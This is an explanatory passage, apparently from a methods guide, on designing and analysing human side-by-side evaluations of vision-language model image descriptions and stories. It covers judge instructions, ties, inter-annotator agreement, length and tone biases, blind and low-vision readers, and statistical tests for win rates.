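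A single overall vote also doesn't show which criterion decided it. Chen, Li and colleagues avoided this by asking separately about relevance, coherence and information richness. By "relevance" they meant how accurately a story describes the images, which is closer to grounding than to relevance as defined earlier.

| Opponent of TARN-VIST | Question | Preferred TARN-VIST | Preferred the opponent | Tie |
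|---|---|---|---|---|
| KE-VIST | Relevance | 67% | 19% | 14% |
| KE-VIST | Coherence | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| PR-VIST | Relevance | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| PR-VIST | Coherence | 62% | 18% | 20% |

TARN-VIST led KE-VIST by more on relevance (48 points) than on coherence (28), but it led PR-VIST by more on coherence (44) than on relevance (30). A single overall vote would have hidden this difference.

Separate questions are useful only if judges keep them apart. *I2I-Bench* (2025), a test of image-editing models, gave its annotators explicit instructions to do this. When asked which edited picture better preserved a person's face, they had to choose the better likeness even if the other picture had fewer visual flaws. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of visual ideas from text-only models, showed annotators one criterion at a time. They could consult a checklist but were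 not to choose the winner by counting the items each text satisfied. The advice against counting also suits image descriptions, because three trivial errors may do less harm than one wrong medicine dose.

*VCap* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure for captions by five recent models. A judge model first lists possible errors and omissions in each caption, and people check every item. They then rank the captions separately for accuracy, completeness and level of detail. The rankings rest on specific claims, so a developer can trace a low rank to its causes. However, the procedure takes longer, and people may look less carefully for errors missing from the list.

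To find bad details, it makes sense to ask judges about unsupported details first, then irrelevant ones, then which text they prefer overall. Judges who have just checked for errors will probably give them more weight in the overall vote, so a team that wants to know which text ordinary readers prefer should ask a different group only the overall question.

### Ties, and pairs in which both texts are bad

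If judges must always name a winner, their votes on nearly equal texts will be close to random. Cheng and colleagues accept a tie when a judge finds it really difficult to choose. In their example, two models describe a pink toy car with a blue helmet on its roof, and the annotator called it a tie because both descriptions were accurate. But one description calls the roof yellow and the other beige, a possible error that the tie doesn't record. The tie also doesn't record that the second description ends with a probably unhelpful remark praising the car's "safe and playful environment for imaginative play".

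A plain tie option also doesn't distinguish two good texts from two bad ones. Chen, Li and colleagues gave their volunteers a neutral option for equally good stories, but no separate option for equally bad ones. Volunteers chose the neutral option in 8% to 28% of their answers, depending on the question and the opponent.

Aubin and colleagues let judges answer "neither" if neither caption described the image accurately, but discarded these votes before calculating the scores. Suppose that of 100 votes, 30 favor model A, 20 favor model B, 10 find both good and 40 find neither good. Without the 40 "neither" votes, model A wins half of the remaining 60, and the result doesn't show that both models often failed. Those 40 pairs are the most useful for finding hallucinated details.

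The answer "neither" can also be unclear. If one caption has a small error and the other a large one, some judges will vote for the better caption and others for "neither", because neither is fully accurate. The four answers that Surikuchi and colleagues offered for stories are clearer because the two extra options, "similarly fine" and "similarly bad", apply only when there is no winner.

Annotators should not use ties to avoid difficult choices. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, they could choose a tie only if they could not name and explain a stable winner. They had a separate flag for faulty items, such as a text that broke off or revealed which model had written it. Without this flag, technical problems would be counted as ties.

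### How many judges see each pair

Passadakis and colleagues had 60 image sequences and ten participants, who each judged six sequences. Each sequence therefore had only one judge, so the rankings can't be used to measure how well judges agreed. The researchers' best system had an average rank of 2.37 for overall quality, ahead of 3.19 for the next best system from another group. The gap may well be real, but a second judge might have ranked the same stories differently.

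Using one judge per item can be reasonable. A team that can collect 300 votes could have one judge for each of 300 pairs or three judges for each of 100. The first option covers more images and is usually better for comparing two models overall. The second is better for deciding about particular texts, such as which ones to correct or publish. Cheng and colleagues combined the two approaches by giving 400 randomly chosen pairs to different annotators, who agreed on 78.2% of them.

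This figure probably leaves out ties, because another table in the paper gives 68.3% with ties included. That table also divides the pairs into four levels of 100 pairs each, by how far apart the two models were in the ranking. Agreement was 81% where the gap was widest, 65% at the two middle levels and 62% where it was narrowest. Anyone testing two similar models should therefore expect more disagreement than the headline figure implies.

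A short calculation shows how much extra judges can help. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each judge finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

An agreement of 0.782 gives a q of about 0.875. The probability that the majority of three judges is right is then

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.96.

The improvement from 87.5% to 96% is an optimistic estimate because judges are not independent and tend to overlook the same small details. Some pairs also have no right answer. Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to different views about which parts of an image deserve emphasis, and a third judge can't settle that.

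The sample of repeated pairs should involve more than two judges. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators chose which of two images better matched a text. Chance-corrected agreement between any two annotators ranged from 0.405 to 0.874. A team with only two judges might have reached very different conclusions about the task depending on which two it had.

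Narrow questions can also improve agreement. In *Devils in Question Relay*, people agreed on 93% of caption pairs about sound and 90% of pairs about video, with "comparable" allowed as an answer. They had reference texts and three specific criteria, including whether the caption mentioned content from the wrong source. Judging photographs is a different task, so these figures are not a fair target for it, but they are some evidence that precise instructions are worth the effort.

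### Choosing, training and paying the judges

CapArena's annotators were graduate students in language technology who had no visual impairments and already knew the task. They tested the method on 100 captions, then discussed and refined the guidelines in workshops. Experts checked samples of their work throughout. The platform flagged annotators who were consistently faster than average, and the team discarded votes made in under five seconds.

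Five seconds is a very low minimum time for a vote. The human descriptions in DOCCI average about 136 words, so reading two texts of that length takes over a minute at 240 words per minute. Someone who votes after 20 seconds can hardly have read both and checked them against the picture. A better rule is to recheck any vote that took less than the estimated reading time.

The paper's first four authors were among the annotators. The platform hid the models' names, but these authors knew the study's aims and may have recognized some models by their style. The 78.2% agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, because the annotators developed the guidelines together. A team that can't find enough outside judges should at least report whether the result changes without the team's own votes.

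Outside judges need practice before their votes count. The annotators for *I2I-Bench* completed about 30 trial pairs and had a manual with good and bad examples for each criterion. A trial for stories should include some clear errors and some borderline cases, such as a story that calls two strangers sisters. The team can then discuss the answers with the judges and correct any instructions they misunderstood.

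Song and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a service that finds people for studies, and paid them £13.41 an hour. To prevent fatigue, they limited each rater to 32 stories, and no rater saw the same image sequence twice. The median time was about 20 minutes. At £13.41 an hour, CapArena's 257 hours would have cost about £3,450.

Aubin and colleagues paid annotators in the Philippines $6 an hour, where the average wage was about $1.50. They capped the total at $300, or about 50 hours, and told the annotators to stop when their time ran out. Judging all 5,000 images once would have left 36 seconds for each. At CapArena's pace, the annotators would have cast only about 1,270 votes in 50 hours. A report should therefore give the number of votes, because the size of the image pool is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. If judges may stop early, they should receive the pairs in random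 order so that the ones they finish are a fair sample.

Hourly pay suits this work better than payment per vote, which rewards judges for checking less.

### An instruction sheet for two visual stories

The sheet below applies these choices to two stories about the same five photographs. It assumes that a family wants to send one of the stories to grandparents who missed the event. A team with another purpose would have to change part 2 and reconsider which invented details to allow in part 1. Judges should save each part before they see the next.

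In this example of a side-by-side comparison, raters use a laptop or larger screen to view five photographs in order at full size, then read two stories about them, A and B. They are not told who or what wrote the stories, and they are reminded that a longer story is not necessarily better. They first highlight only the words they would have to change or delete because the photographs contradict or do not support them. These errors include people, animals, objects and places that are not there, wrong colors, numbers, positions, actions and quotations from signs, and names or pronouns that stop referring to the same person. Any photograph can support a detail, but a detail placed in a particular scene must match the photograph of that scene. Raters accept names, feelings and family relationships that fit the photographs, and events between two photographs that those photographs make likely.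 If a cake is whole in one photograph and half gone in the next, the story may say that the guests ate some, but not that somebody dropped it. Words like "perhaps" do not excuse an error, so raters highlight "cat" in "perhaps a cat was watching" if no photograph shows one. They then choose the story with the more serious unsupported details, or answer "both about equally" or "neither has any". Next, on clean copies, they highlight details, true or not, that would not help grandparents who could not come understand what happened, who was there or what the day was like. The color of a fire door is probably irrelevant, unless the children hide behind that door later in the story. Raters may highlight the same words in both steps. They then choose the story with more irrelevant details that get in the reader's way, with the same two alternative answers. Finally, they choose which story they would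 rather send to the grandparents, even if they found more errors in it, or answer that both are equally good or equally bad. They explain in one sentence what decided their choice and name anything important that either story leaves out. Raters can report a problem if a photograph does not open, a story breaks off, the two stories are identical, or the text reveals who or what wrote it, but not because a choice is difficult.

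## What side-by-side judges catch and what they miss

Even with good instructions, judges easily find some errors but overlook others, and they sometimes favor a text for its style. Some of these weaknesses are simple to fix, but others limit what we can learn from judges' votes.

### What judges catch

A person can check anything a text says, but an automatic check often covers only a fixed list. CHAIR, the measure that Rohrbach and colleagues used in 2018, counts any object named in a caption as a hallucination if it is missing from the photograph's object list. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) reports a manual check of captions that CHAIR had flagged, in which over 55% of the supposed hallucinations had been wrongly flagged. Some captions mentioned an object only to say that it was absent. In other cases the object was there,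 but the people whose captions supplied the list had left it out, as they often do with the table under a meal. A person who reads the whole sentence and looks at the photograph can avoid both mistakes.

Judges also notice text that is completely off topic. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed people pairs of texts by language models, some of which included an answer to a different request. Judges rated the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time. These mismatches were obvious, so the result doesn't show that judges would notice one irrelevant detail in an otherwise relevant text. Judges also reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers. Pairing an answer with the wrong request doesn't make it less true, so a bad first impression apparently led them to see errors that weren't there.

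A judge can treat an invented wheelchair ramp as worse than an invented cup, while a simple count of errors weights them equally. But judges' priorities may differ from the team's. In the same study, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The best evidence for comparing texts comes from a study of blind and low-vision people. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 participants to find unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. For three images, each participant received one description. For another three, they received a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the last three, a program merged the nine descriptions and summarized where they agreed and differed.

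| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reported per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Errors and speculation correctly reported, total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms, total | 5 | 17 | 13 |

When participants had several descriptions, they cited inconsistency for about 95% of the claims they reported. They raised more false alarms than with one description, but false alarms did not make up a larger share of their reports on errors and speculation. A judge in an ordinary side-by-side comparison has only two texts, so will find fewer disagreements, but can check the image to settle them.

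### Length that passes for quality

A longer description often contains more information, so judges may use length as a shortcut. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) separated length from information. For each of 5,000 COCO photographs, they used GPT-4o-mini to make two longer versions of a human caption. One version merged the content of all five human captions, and the other padded a single caption without adding information. The padded version of "There are three girls playing a video game together" began "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls". The merged version added that the girls were young, sitting next to each other, and using a Nintendo Wii with wheels.

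The researchers define a description as more specific if it fits fewer other images. To measure this, they used CLIP to score each description against its own photograph and the other 4,999. The measure is the position of the right photograph in the resulting ranking:

rank = 1 + (number of other photographs that score higher).

A rank of 1 means that the description picks out its own photograph best. The average rank was 12.2 for the merged descriptions, 26.8 for the original captions and 34.2 for the padded ones. Padding therefore made the captions longer but not more specific.

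Thirty people then each saw 30 images, each with two descriptions, and chose the description they would prefer if they couldn't see the image. To compare merged and padded descriptions, the researchers picked ones of similar length. After a further statistical adjustment for length, the odds that people would choose a merged description were about four times those for a padded one (a regression coefficient of 1.40). In a separate test, people also found the merged descriptions more informative.

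The instructions warned participants that a long description might contain less information than a short one. The study therefore shows that judges given this warning can recognize empty text, but it doesn't show how much the warning helped, because every participant received it. The result also concerns specificity, not truth or relevance. Kapur and colleagues point out that mentioning a red-roofed house in the background can make a description more specific even if the reader has no use for that detail. One of their padded captions explains what a hot dog is, which is true but irrelevant.

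Public votes suggest that length has a strong effect when nobody controls for it. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, analyzed 30,000 conversations in which members of the public compared two anonymous VLMs. They estimated the influence of style with a model of the form

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz)).

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, z is the normalized difference in the length of their answers, and γ is how much length affects the vote. The full calculation has similar terms for headings, lists and bold type. γ was 0.46 for requests to describe an image, the highest of any category, and 0.19 for homework questions. If two models are equally strong and z is 1, the one with the longer answer wins 61% of the votes on descriptions and 55% on homework.

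The number of names in an answer, which the researchers used as a rough measure of specificity, had little influence on votes about descriptions (0.09). This doesn't contradict the experiment with padded captions, because a description of a photograph of three girls on a stool may not need any names, and the public voters weren't warned about length.

The simplest remedy is to put that warning in the instructions. A team can also prompt both models to be brief, but the wording of the prompt matters. When Kapur and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and slightly more specific. With a 200-character limit, they were less specific than with the concise prompt. Adjusting the votes for length afterwards is useful as a second analysis but shouldn't replace the first. If one model writes more because it recognizes more in the image, the adjustment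 may remove part of a real advantage.

### Confident wording and polished prose

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people miss more errors in confident text. They had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers checked the texts for factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

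| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative texts had the most errors according to the researchers and the fewest according to the crowdworkers. The researchers' subset had only about 60 texts per tone, so their figures are rough, and they knew what they were looking for. But the gap between the two groups in the last row is too large to dismiss. The crowdworkers also missed repetition in polished text, finding it in 3.2% of texts with complex language, while the researchers found it in 15.2%.

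These were text-only models from 2023, but later work with images suggests the same. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people ranked answers by GPT-4V, Gemini and expert human describers. The blind and low-vision participants rated all three sources plausible, averaging 0.84 out of 1. Interviews showed that extensive detail made answers seem more correct to them. Answers from GPT-4V and the experts often included a warning that the photograph was too poor to be sure. Gemini's answers included one less often, and participants trusted them even though they were short. An honest warning about a blurry picture can thus make readers trust a text less. One of Chen, Iyer and Pavel's participants likewise considered a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among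 those with the most factual errors.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the wording of a VLM's messages in a controlled experiment with 210 people. Participants read recorded conversations in which a person told the VLM which puzzle pieces to place, and judged whether each choice was correct. Those who saw only the model's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices and could not tell right choices from wrong ones. For another group, the researchers added an exact description of each piece and an expression of uncertainty wherever the model was wrong. This group accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. The researchers placed these hedges knowing which choices were wrong. Hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty could do more harm than good.

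These later results come from people who could not see the image or the puzzle board, so they don't show how much confident wording misleads a judge who can see them. Such a judge can check a claim, but will do so only if something prompts them to. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that detect hallucinations in captions, warns that errors by strong models are often hard to see at first glance. Its annotators therefore judged one sentence at a time.

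Asking about errors before asking for an overall preference also helps. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed the errors more closely when the same people had just checked for them. A team can measure what its judges miss by planting known errors. Kapur and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini change one detail in each of 37 accurate captions to make it wrong. They did this to test their specificity measure, but the same method would work for testing people. If judges find only 12 of 20 planted errors, their count of real errors is probably too low.

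### Errors that a vote hides

An error that appears in both texts gives neither an advantage. If both descriptions of the shelter's dog mention a collar, the judge may not think to check whether it has one. Shared errors are likely when the texts come from the same model, since Zheng and colleagues found that most invented objects appeared in answers to more than one prompt. Different models may also share errors if they learned similar patterns from similar captions.

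Agreement between models can make an error more convincing. A participant in Chen, Iyer and Pavel's study felt "pretty secure" about details on which all the models agreed. Trusting those details is sensible for somebody who can't see the image, but it fails when the models make the same mistake. A judge who can see the image should check the claims the texts share as well as those on which they differ.

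A single vote also combines invented details with omissions. Suppose one description of the dog has five useful, correct details and an invented collar, while another has three useful, correct details and no errors. If a judge gives one point for each useful detail and subtracts w points for the collar, the first description wins whenever

5 − w > 3,

that is, whenever w is less than 2. A judge who considers the collar a small slip will choose the first description, and one who worries about misleading an adopter will choose the second. Both may have noticed the collar, but neither vote records it.

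Some evidence suggests that completeness usually affects judges' overall scores more than the absence of invented details. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025), 25 sighted people scored directions that VLMs had written for blind pedestrians. A text's overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with whether it contained everything the pedestrian needed, but only 0.35 with the absence of hallucinations, the lowest of all the criteria. Part of the difference comes from the scales, because judges answered the hallucination question with yes or no and rated the other criteria from 1 to 5. The hallucination question also covered repetition and steps in the wrong order. Still, a text could get a good overall score despite an invented detail.

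Asking judges about errors and omissions separately solves most of this problem. *RLHF-V* (2023), an early study of training VLMs on human feedback, found that a model learned more efficiently from corrections to the faulty parts of a text than from overall rankings. Unlike a ranking, a correction identifies the error. The result is about training, but this reason applies to judging too.

### How a winning model can be wrong in a third of its texts

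Suppose model A hallucinates in 30 of 100 texts and model B in 40 texts about the same images, and that the two models' errors are independent. Then neither text contains a hallucination for 42 images, both do for 12, only B's does for 28, and only A's does for 18. If judges notice every hallucination and vote on nothing else, A wins 28 to 18 with 54 ties. A therefore gets 61% of the votes that aren't ties, although 30% of its texts contain hallucinations.

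Very different error rates can produce the same result.

| A's texts with a hallucination | B's texts with a hallucination | A's share of votes that name a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.6% | 61% |
| 30% | 40% | 61% |
| 80% | 86% | 61% |

The same pair of error rates can produce different side-by-side results, depending on how often the two models fail on the same images. For example, model A might fail on 30 of 100 images and model B on 40. If B fails on all 30 images where A fails, then only B fails on the other 10, and A wins every vote that names a winner. If the models never fail on the same image, A wins 40 votes to 30, or 57%.

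Real judges also vote on style, which can reverse the outcome. If they choose B for its livelier prose in 35 of the 54 cases that errors don't decide, and choose A in the other 19, B wins by 53 votes to 47 even though it hallucinates more often.

More votes won't solve this problem, because they only make the estimate of the preference more precise. The team has to ask a separate question about each text, such as whether it contains any unsupported detail, and report the answers next to the share of wins. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, annotators compared videos in pairs and also scored each one separately. If the scores clearly favored one video but the comparison favored the other, the researchers followed the scores. For image descriptions, it would be better to keep both results, since a clumsy but accurate text may deserve to lose on style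 and still be the safer choice.

### Effort, knowledge and priorities

Checking facts takes more work than forming an impression. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair for error checks and £0.30 for overall ratings. Their judges agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a chance-corrected scale), partly because a refusal is obvious and a fact may need looking up. Tired judges can still form an impression of a text after they stop checking it. Short sessions help, as do errors planted throughout a session, which show whether a judge has begun to miss more of them. *HalDec-Bench* monitored its annotators continuously and replaced those who fell below its standard.

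Even careful judges may lack the knowledge to spot some errors. Somebody who doesn't read Korean can't tell whether a description misquotes a Korean shop sign, and few people can check the name of a valve in a photograph of a boiler. The team should send such images to people who know the language or the subject. In other cases, the photograph doesn't show enough for anyone to judge. In their diary study of blind and low-vision people, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues first decided whether a photograph contained enough evidence to answer the user's question, and judged whether the answer was correct only if it did. Side-by-side judges also need to be able to answer "I can't tell from this image", or they will have to guess.

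Differences in priorities are harder to remove. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how people judge the look of images, found that judges agreed more when comparing pairs than when giving ratings. Judges' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. But even with pairs, one judge never declared a tie and another declared one in 25.7% of cases. Judges who often chose a tie tended to agree less with the group. Clearer instructions may narrow such gaps, but they can't establish whether a reader would rather know about the bride's dress or the guests.

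### What open public voting adds

A platform that anyone can use has far more judges than a research team can recruit. Chou and colleagues' 30,000 comparisons came from about 14,000 people writing in 90 languages. Users asked their own questions, mostly about their own images, which tested the models on situations a researcher might not think of. They then voted on two answers without knowing which of 17 models had written them. The votes date from 2024, so the ranking of the models is out of date.

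The public votes were also fairly consistent with those of trained people. Four doctoral students judged a sample of the comparisons, and the ranking from their votes had a correlation of 0.87 with the public ranking. On 100 comparisons, public voters and students agreed 72% of the time when ties were left out, and the students agreed with each other 77% of the time. However, the students were also voting for the answer they preferred, so the agreement shows that public votes are a good guide to preference but doesn't show that either group checked the facts. Chou and colleagues stress that their data measures preference rather than factual accuracy.

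The platform requires no registration and can't control who votes or why. The researchers infer from the languages and topics that most users live in North America, Europe and East Asia and work in technical fields. Medical images and assistance for blind people are underrepresented. InternVL2, an open model, ranked fourth in conversations in Chinese and fourteenth in Russian. The difference may be due to its command of the two languages, the voters' tastes or the questions they asked.

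Voters could also mark both texts as bad. They did so in 11% of comparisons of image descriptions, the lowest share of any category, and in 31% of homework comparisons. Chou and colleagues suspect that VLMs usually get the main subject of a picture right, so voters choose based on style. Voters may also notice a wrong homework answer more easily than an invented cup in the corner of a photograph. The votes alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so a low share of "both bad" votes is weak evidence that the descriptions were accurate.

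### Readers who cannot see the image

If a description is for blind and low-vision people, their preferences should count the most, but they can't check it against the image. Kim and colleagues therefore divided the work. Eight blind and low-vision people took part in two rounds of tests, six in the first and four in the second, with two in both. They judged whether directions for tasks such as entering a particular shop reduced their fear, told them what to do, and were complete and concise.

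In the first round, participants asked for a short overview followed by specific details. They wanted distances in meters or steps and disliked generic warnings to watch out for cars, which are irrelevant if they could apply to any street. In the second round, they strongly preferred texts in the new format. They also consistently preferred texts that a person had edited, without knowing which ones had been edited. They disagreed about how much detail to include. There were only eight participants, seven of them men, so their answers are better evidence of what to ask about than of what blind people in general prefer.

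The 25 sighted judges then checked details they could see, such as whether the directions and distances matched the photograph, and found that VLMs often got these wrong. The precise distances that the blind participants had asked for are therefore a common source of errors, and a wrong number of steps sounds just as helpful as a right one. The paper's own example of an improved text, which guides the reader to a building on the left, contains an error. One step reads "Turn right in the 10 o'clock direction", but ten o'clock is to the left. A reader can notice this contradiction without seeing the photograph, but would need the photograph to notice a wrong distance.

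A team that writes for blind readers should have blind and low-vision judges decide which text is more useful, and sighted judges check both texts against the image. Sighted people who imagine being blind are a poor substitute for the first group, because they have to guess what a cane user needs to know.

Blind readers also check descriptions in daily life by comparing several apps, retaking the photograph from another angle, or using touch. One of Chen, Iyer and Pavel's participants pointed out that someone holding a medicine bottle can feel whether it is square or round, and can distrust a model that gets the shape wrong. *Beyond Being Accurate* mentions a system that let blind people explore an image by touch in several layers, which made them more skeptical of AI errors than captions alone did. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), one participant scans the barcode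 on a can, then checks whether the AI's description matches.

These methods miss many errors. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind and low-vision people found only half of a program's mistakes in recognizing food items, even after several attempts, possibly because the packages had similar shapes and sizes. Comparing descriptions also casts doubt on correct details that only one model mentions. One participant in Chen, Iyer and Pavel's study flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because the other descriptions left it out. For documents or money, one participant in the barcode study hangs up and calls a human volunteer if the AI's answers seem odd, rather than relying on comparisons.

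## Counting the votes and choosing the examples

The votes from a side-by-side comparison are a sample. Other photographs or judges would have produced slightly different totals, so a team has to work out how much of a lead could be luck before it names a winner. It also has to choose which pairs to print, because readers usually see only the few texts that are printed.

### One result from start to finish

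Suppose a test uses 100 photographs, with one vote on each. Judges prefer model A's text in 46 pairs and model B's in 24, and call the other 30 a tie. The report should give all three numbers. "A won 66% of the decided pairs" leaves out the ties, and "A won 46%" could suggest that A lost. With 930 ties instead of 30, A would still have won 66% of the decided pairs, but the choice of model would hardly matter.

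The usual test starts by assuming that judges have no preference. Each of the 70 decided pairs is then like a coin toss. The expected number of wins for A is 35, with a standard deviation of √(70 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.18. A has 11 more wins than that, so

z = (46 − 35) / 4.18 = 2.63.

Fair coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, with a probability p of about 0.009, or 0.012 by an exact calculation. Both values are below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The p-value is not the probability that the two models are equally good, and it doesn't measure the size of the preference.

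A confidence interval gives a better idea of the size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for win rates because it stays reliable when a share is close to 0 or 1. If s is A's share of the n decided pairs and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

(s + k²/2n ± k√(s(1 − s)/n + k²/4n²)) / (1 + k²/n).

With s = 46/70 and n = 70, the interval runs from 54% to 76%. The data therefore fit anything from a slight preference for A to a three-to-one preference.

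The team can include ties by scoring each pair 1 if A wins, −1 if B wins and 0 for a tie. The average score is 0.22, so A leads by 22 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 38. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis, which uses the difference between two models on each question instead of comparing their overall averages.

Pairing also matters when judges check each text separately for unsupported details. In the earlier example, 30 of A's 100 texts and 40 of B's contained hallucinations. If the errors are independent, only B is wrong on 28 images and only A on 18. Testing 28 against 18 gives a p of about 0.14, so the gap could easily be luck. If B instead fails on every image where A does, the counts are 10 and 0, and p is about 0.002. Readers therefore can't tell how strong the evidence is from the two error rates alone.

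### How many pairs a test needs

A test's power is the probability that it will detect a preference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Miller gives a general formula for the number of questions, which for votes becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance limit, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and d is the distance between the true preference and an even split. For a true preference of 55 to 45, d is 0.05 and n is about 780.

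| True preference among decided pairs | Decided pairs for 80% power | All pairs, if 30% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 4,900 | 7,000 |
| 55 to 45 | 780 | 1,100 |
| 60 to 40 | 200 | 280 |
| 65 to 35 | 87 | 120 |

At CapArena's pace of 142 seconds per vote, 1,100 pairs would take about 43 hours. That is practical for a company choosing a model, but it would have been too long for most of the story studies described earlier.

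A test with 70 decided pairs would detect a 55 to 45 preference for model A about 12% of the time. A would need at least 44 wins (63%) for a significant result, so any significant win for A would overstate the true preference. It is also a mistake to treat a nonsignificant result from a small test as proof that two models are equal. A wide interval shows that the test had too few pairs to tell.

### Agreement beyond chance

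Two judges who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. Corrected agreement measures how far real judges get from that level towards perfect agreement:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

The annotators in Cheng and colleagues' study agreed on 78.2% of the repeated pairs, excluding ties. Chance agreement would be 50%, so agreement corrected for chance is (0.782 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.56.

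With ties included, raw agreement was 68.3%, but chance agreement was also lower because judges had three possible answers. The chance level depends on how often judges chose a tie. If they did so between 10% and 33% of the time and split their other votes evenly, agreement corrected for chance would be between 0.46 and 0.52. The fall in raw agreement from 78.2% to 68.3% therefore makes the judges look more inconsistent than they were.

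Chance agreement can be much higher than 50% when one model wins most of the votes. If two judges each pick that model at random 90% of the time, they will agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A report should state the chance level it used and how often judges gave each answer.

When judges often disagree, a single vote is weak evidence about one pair of texts, but the overall result can still be useful. Judges may differ on whether an omission is worse than an invented cup and still prefer A on average.

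### Several votes on one image

Suppose ten judges vote on each of ten images, and on every image all ten choose the same text. A wins on seven images and B on three. Because the judges all read the same ten pairs of texts, the test has only ten separate results, and a split of 7 to 3 has a p of 0.34. Treating the votes as 100 independent results would give a split of 70 to 30 and a z of 4, which would make the evidence for A look overwhelming.

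Real judges agree less than this, so each extra vote adds some information. If each image gets m votes and r is the correlation between votes on the same image, then

equivalent number of independent votes = total votes / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

For a two-way choice with both answers equally common, r equals the corrected agreement. If r is 0.56, three votes on each of 100 images carry as much information as about 140 independent votes, while one vote on each of 300 images gives the full 300. Even collecting 100 votes on each of the 100 images would raise the 140 only to about 180.

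Miller found the same problem in tests of language models that ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. Accounting for these groups of related questions made the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, 1.1 to 3 times as large in three such tests.

A practical remedy is to resample by image. A program draws 100 images at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the votes on each image it draws, calculates A's lead, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Chandrahas (2026) provides this method in *evalci*, a free software library. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses it to resample whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.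 Miller considers resampling unnecessary in simple cases, where a formula gives the same answer.

The team should resample the largest unit within which votes are related, which may be the album for stories written from photo albums. If there were only a few judges, the team should also recalculate the result leaving out one judge at a time, because one judge who strongly prefers long texts could account for much of the lead.

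### Putting many models on one scale

Five models form ten pairings, and a table of ten win rates is hard to read. Some pairings may also have few votes or none. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, gives each model a single score. If A's score is a and B's is b,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The formula from *VisionArena*, without its term for length, gives a score difference of ln(46/24) = 0.65 for 46 wins to 24. That is about 113 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

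The method becomes useful with a third model. If B beats C by 60 to 40, their scores differ by 0.41. A's score is then 1.06 above C's, so the method predicts that A would win 74% of decided votes against C, even if no judge compared the two. When judges have compared every pairing, the score differences rarely add up exactly, so a program looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so one model's score can be fixed at zero.

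A single scale can't represent preferences that form a circle. Suppose judges prefer model A to B for accuracy, B to C for completeness and C to A for lively style, each by 60 to 40. With equal numbers of votes, the best fit gives all three models the same score and wrongly predicts an even split in every pairing. A report should therefore print the win rates for each pairing next to the scores.

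The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so a study also has to decide how to handle them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two options that the public voting site Chatbot Arena has used or suggested. One drops the ties, which leaves the difference between A and B at 0.65. The other counts a tie as half a win for each side, which makes the result 61 to 39 and the difference only 0.45. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) adopts a third option, which adds a separate number for how common ties are. With two models, this also gives 0.65, but it keeps the information about ties. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both treated ties the same way.

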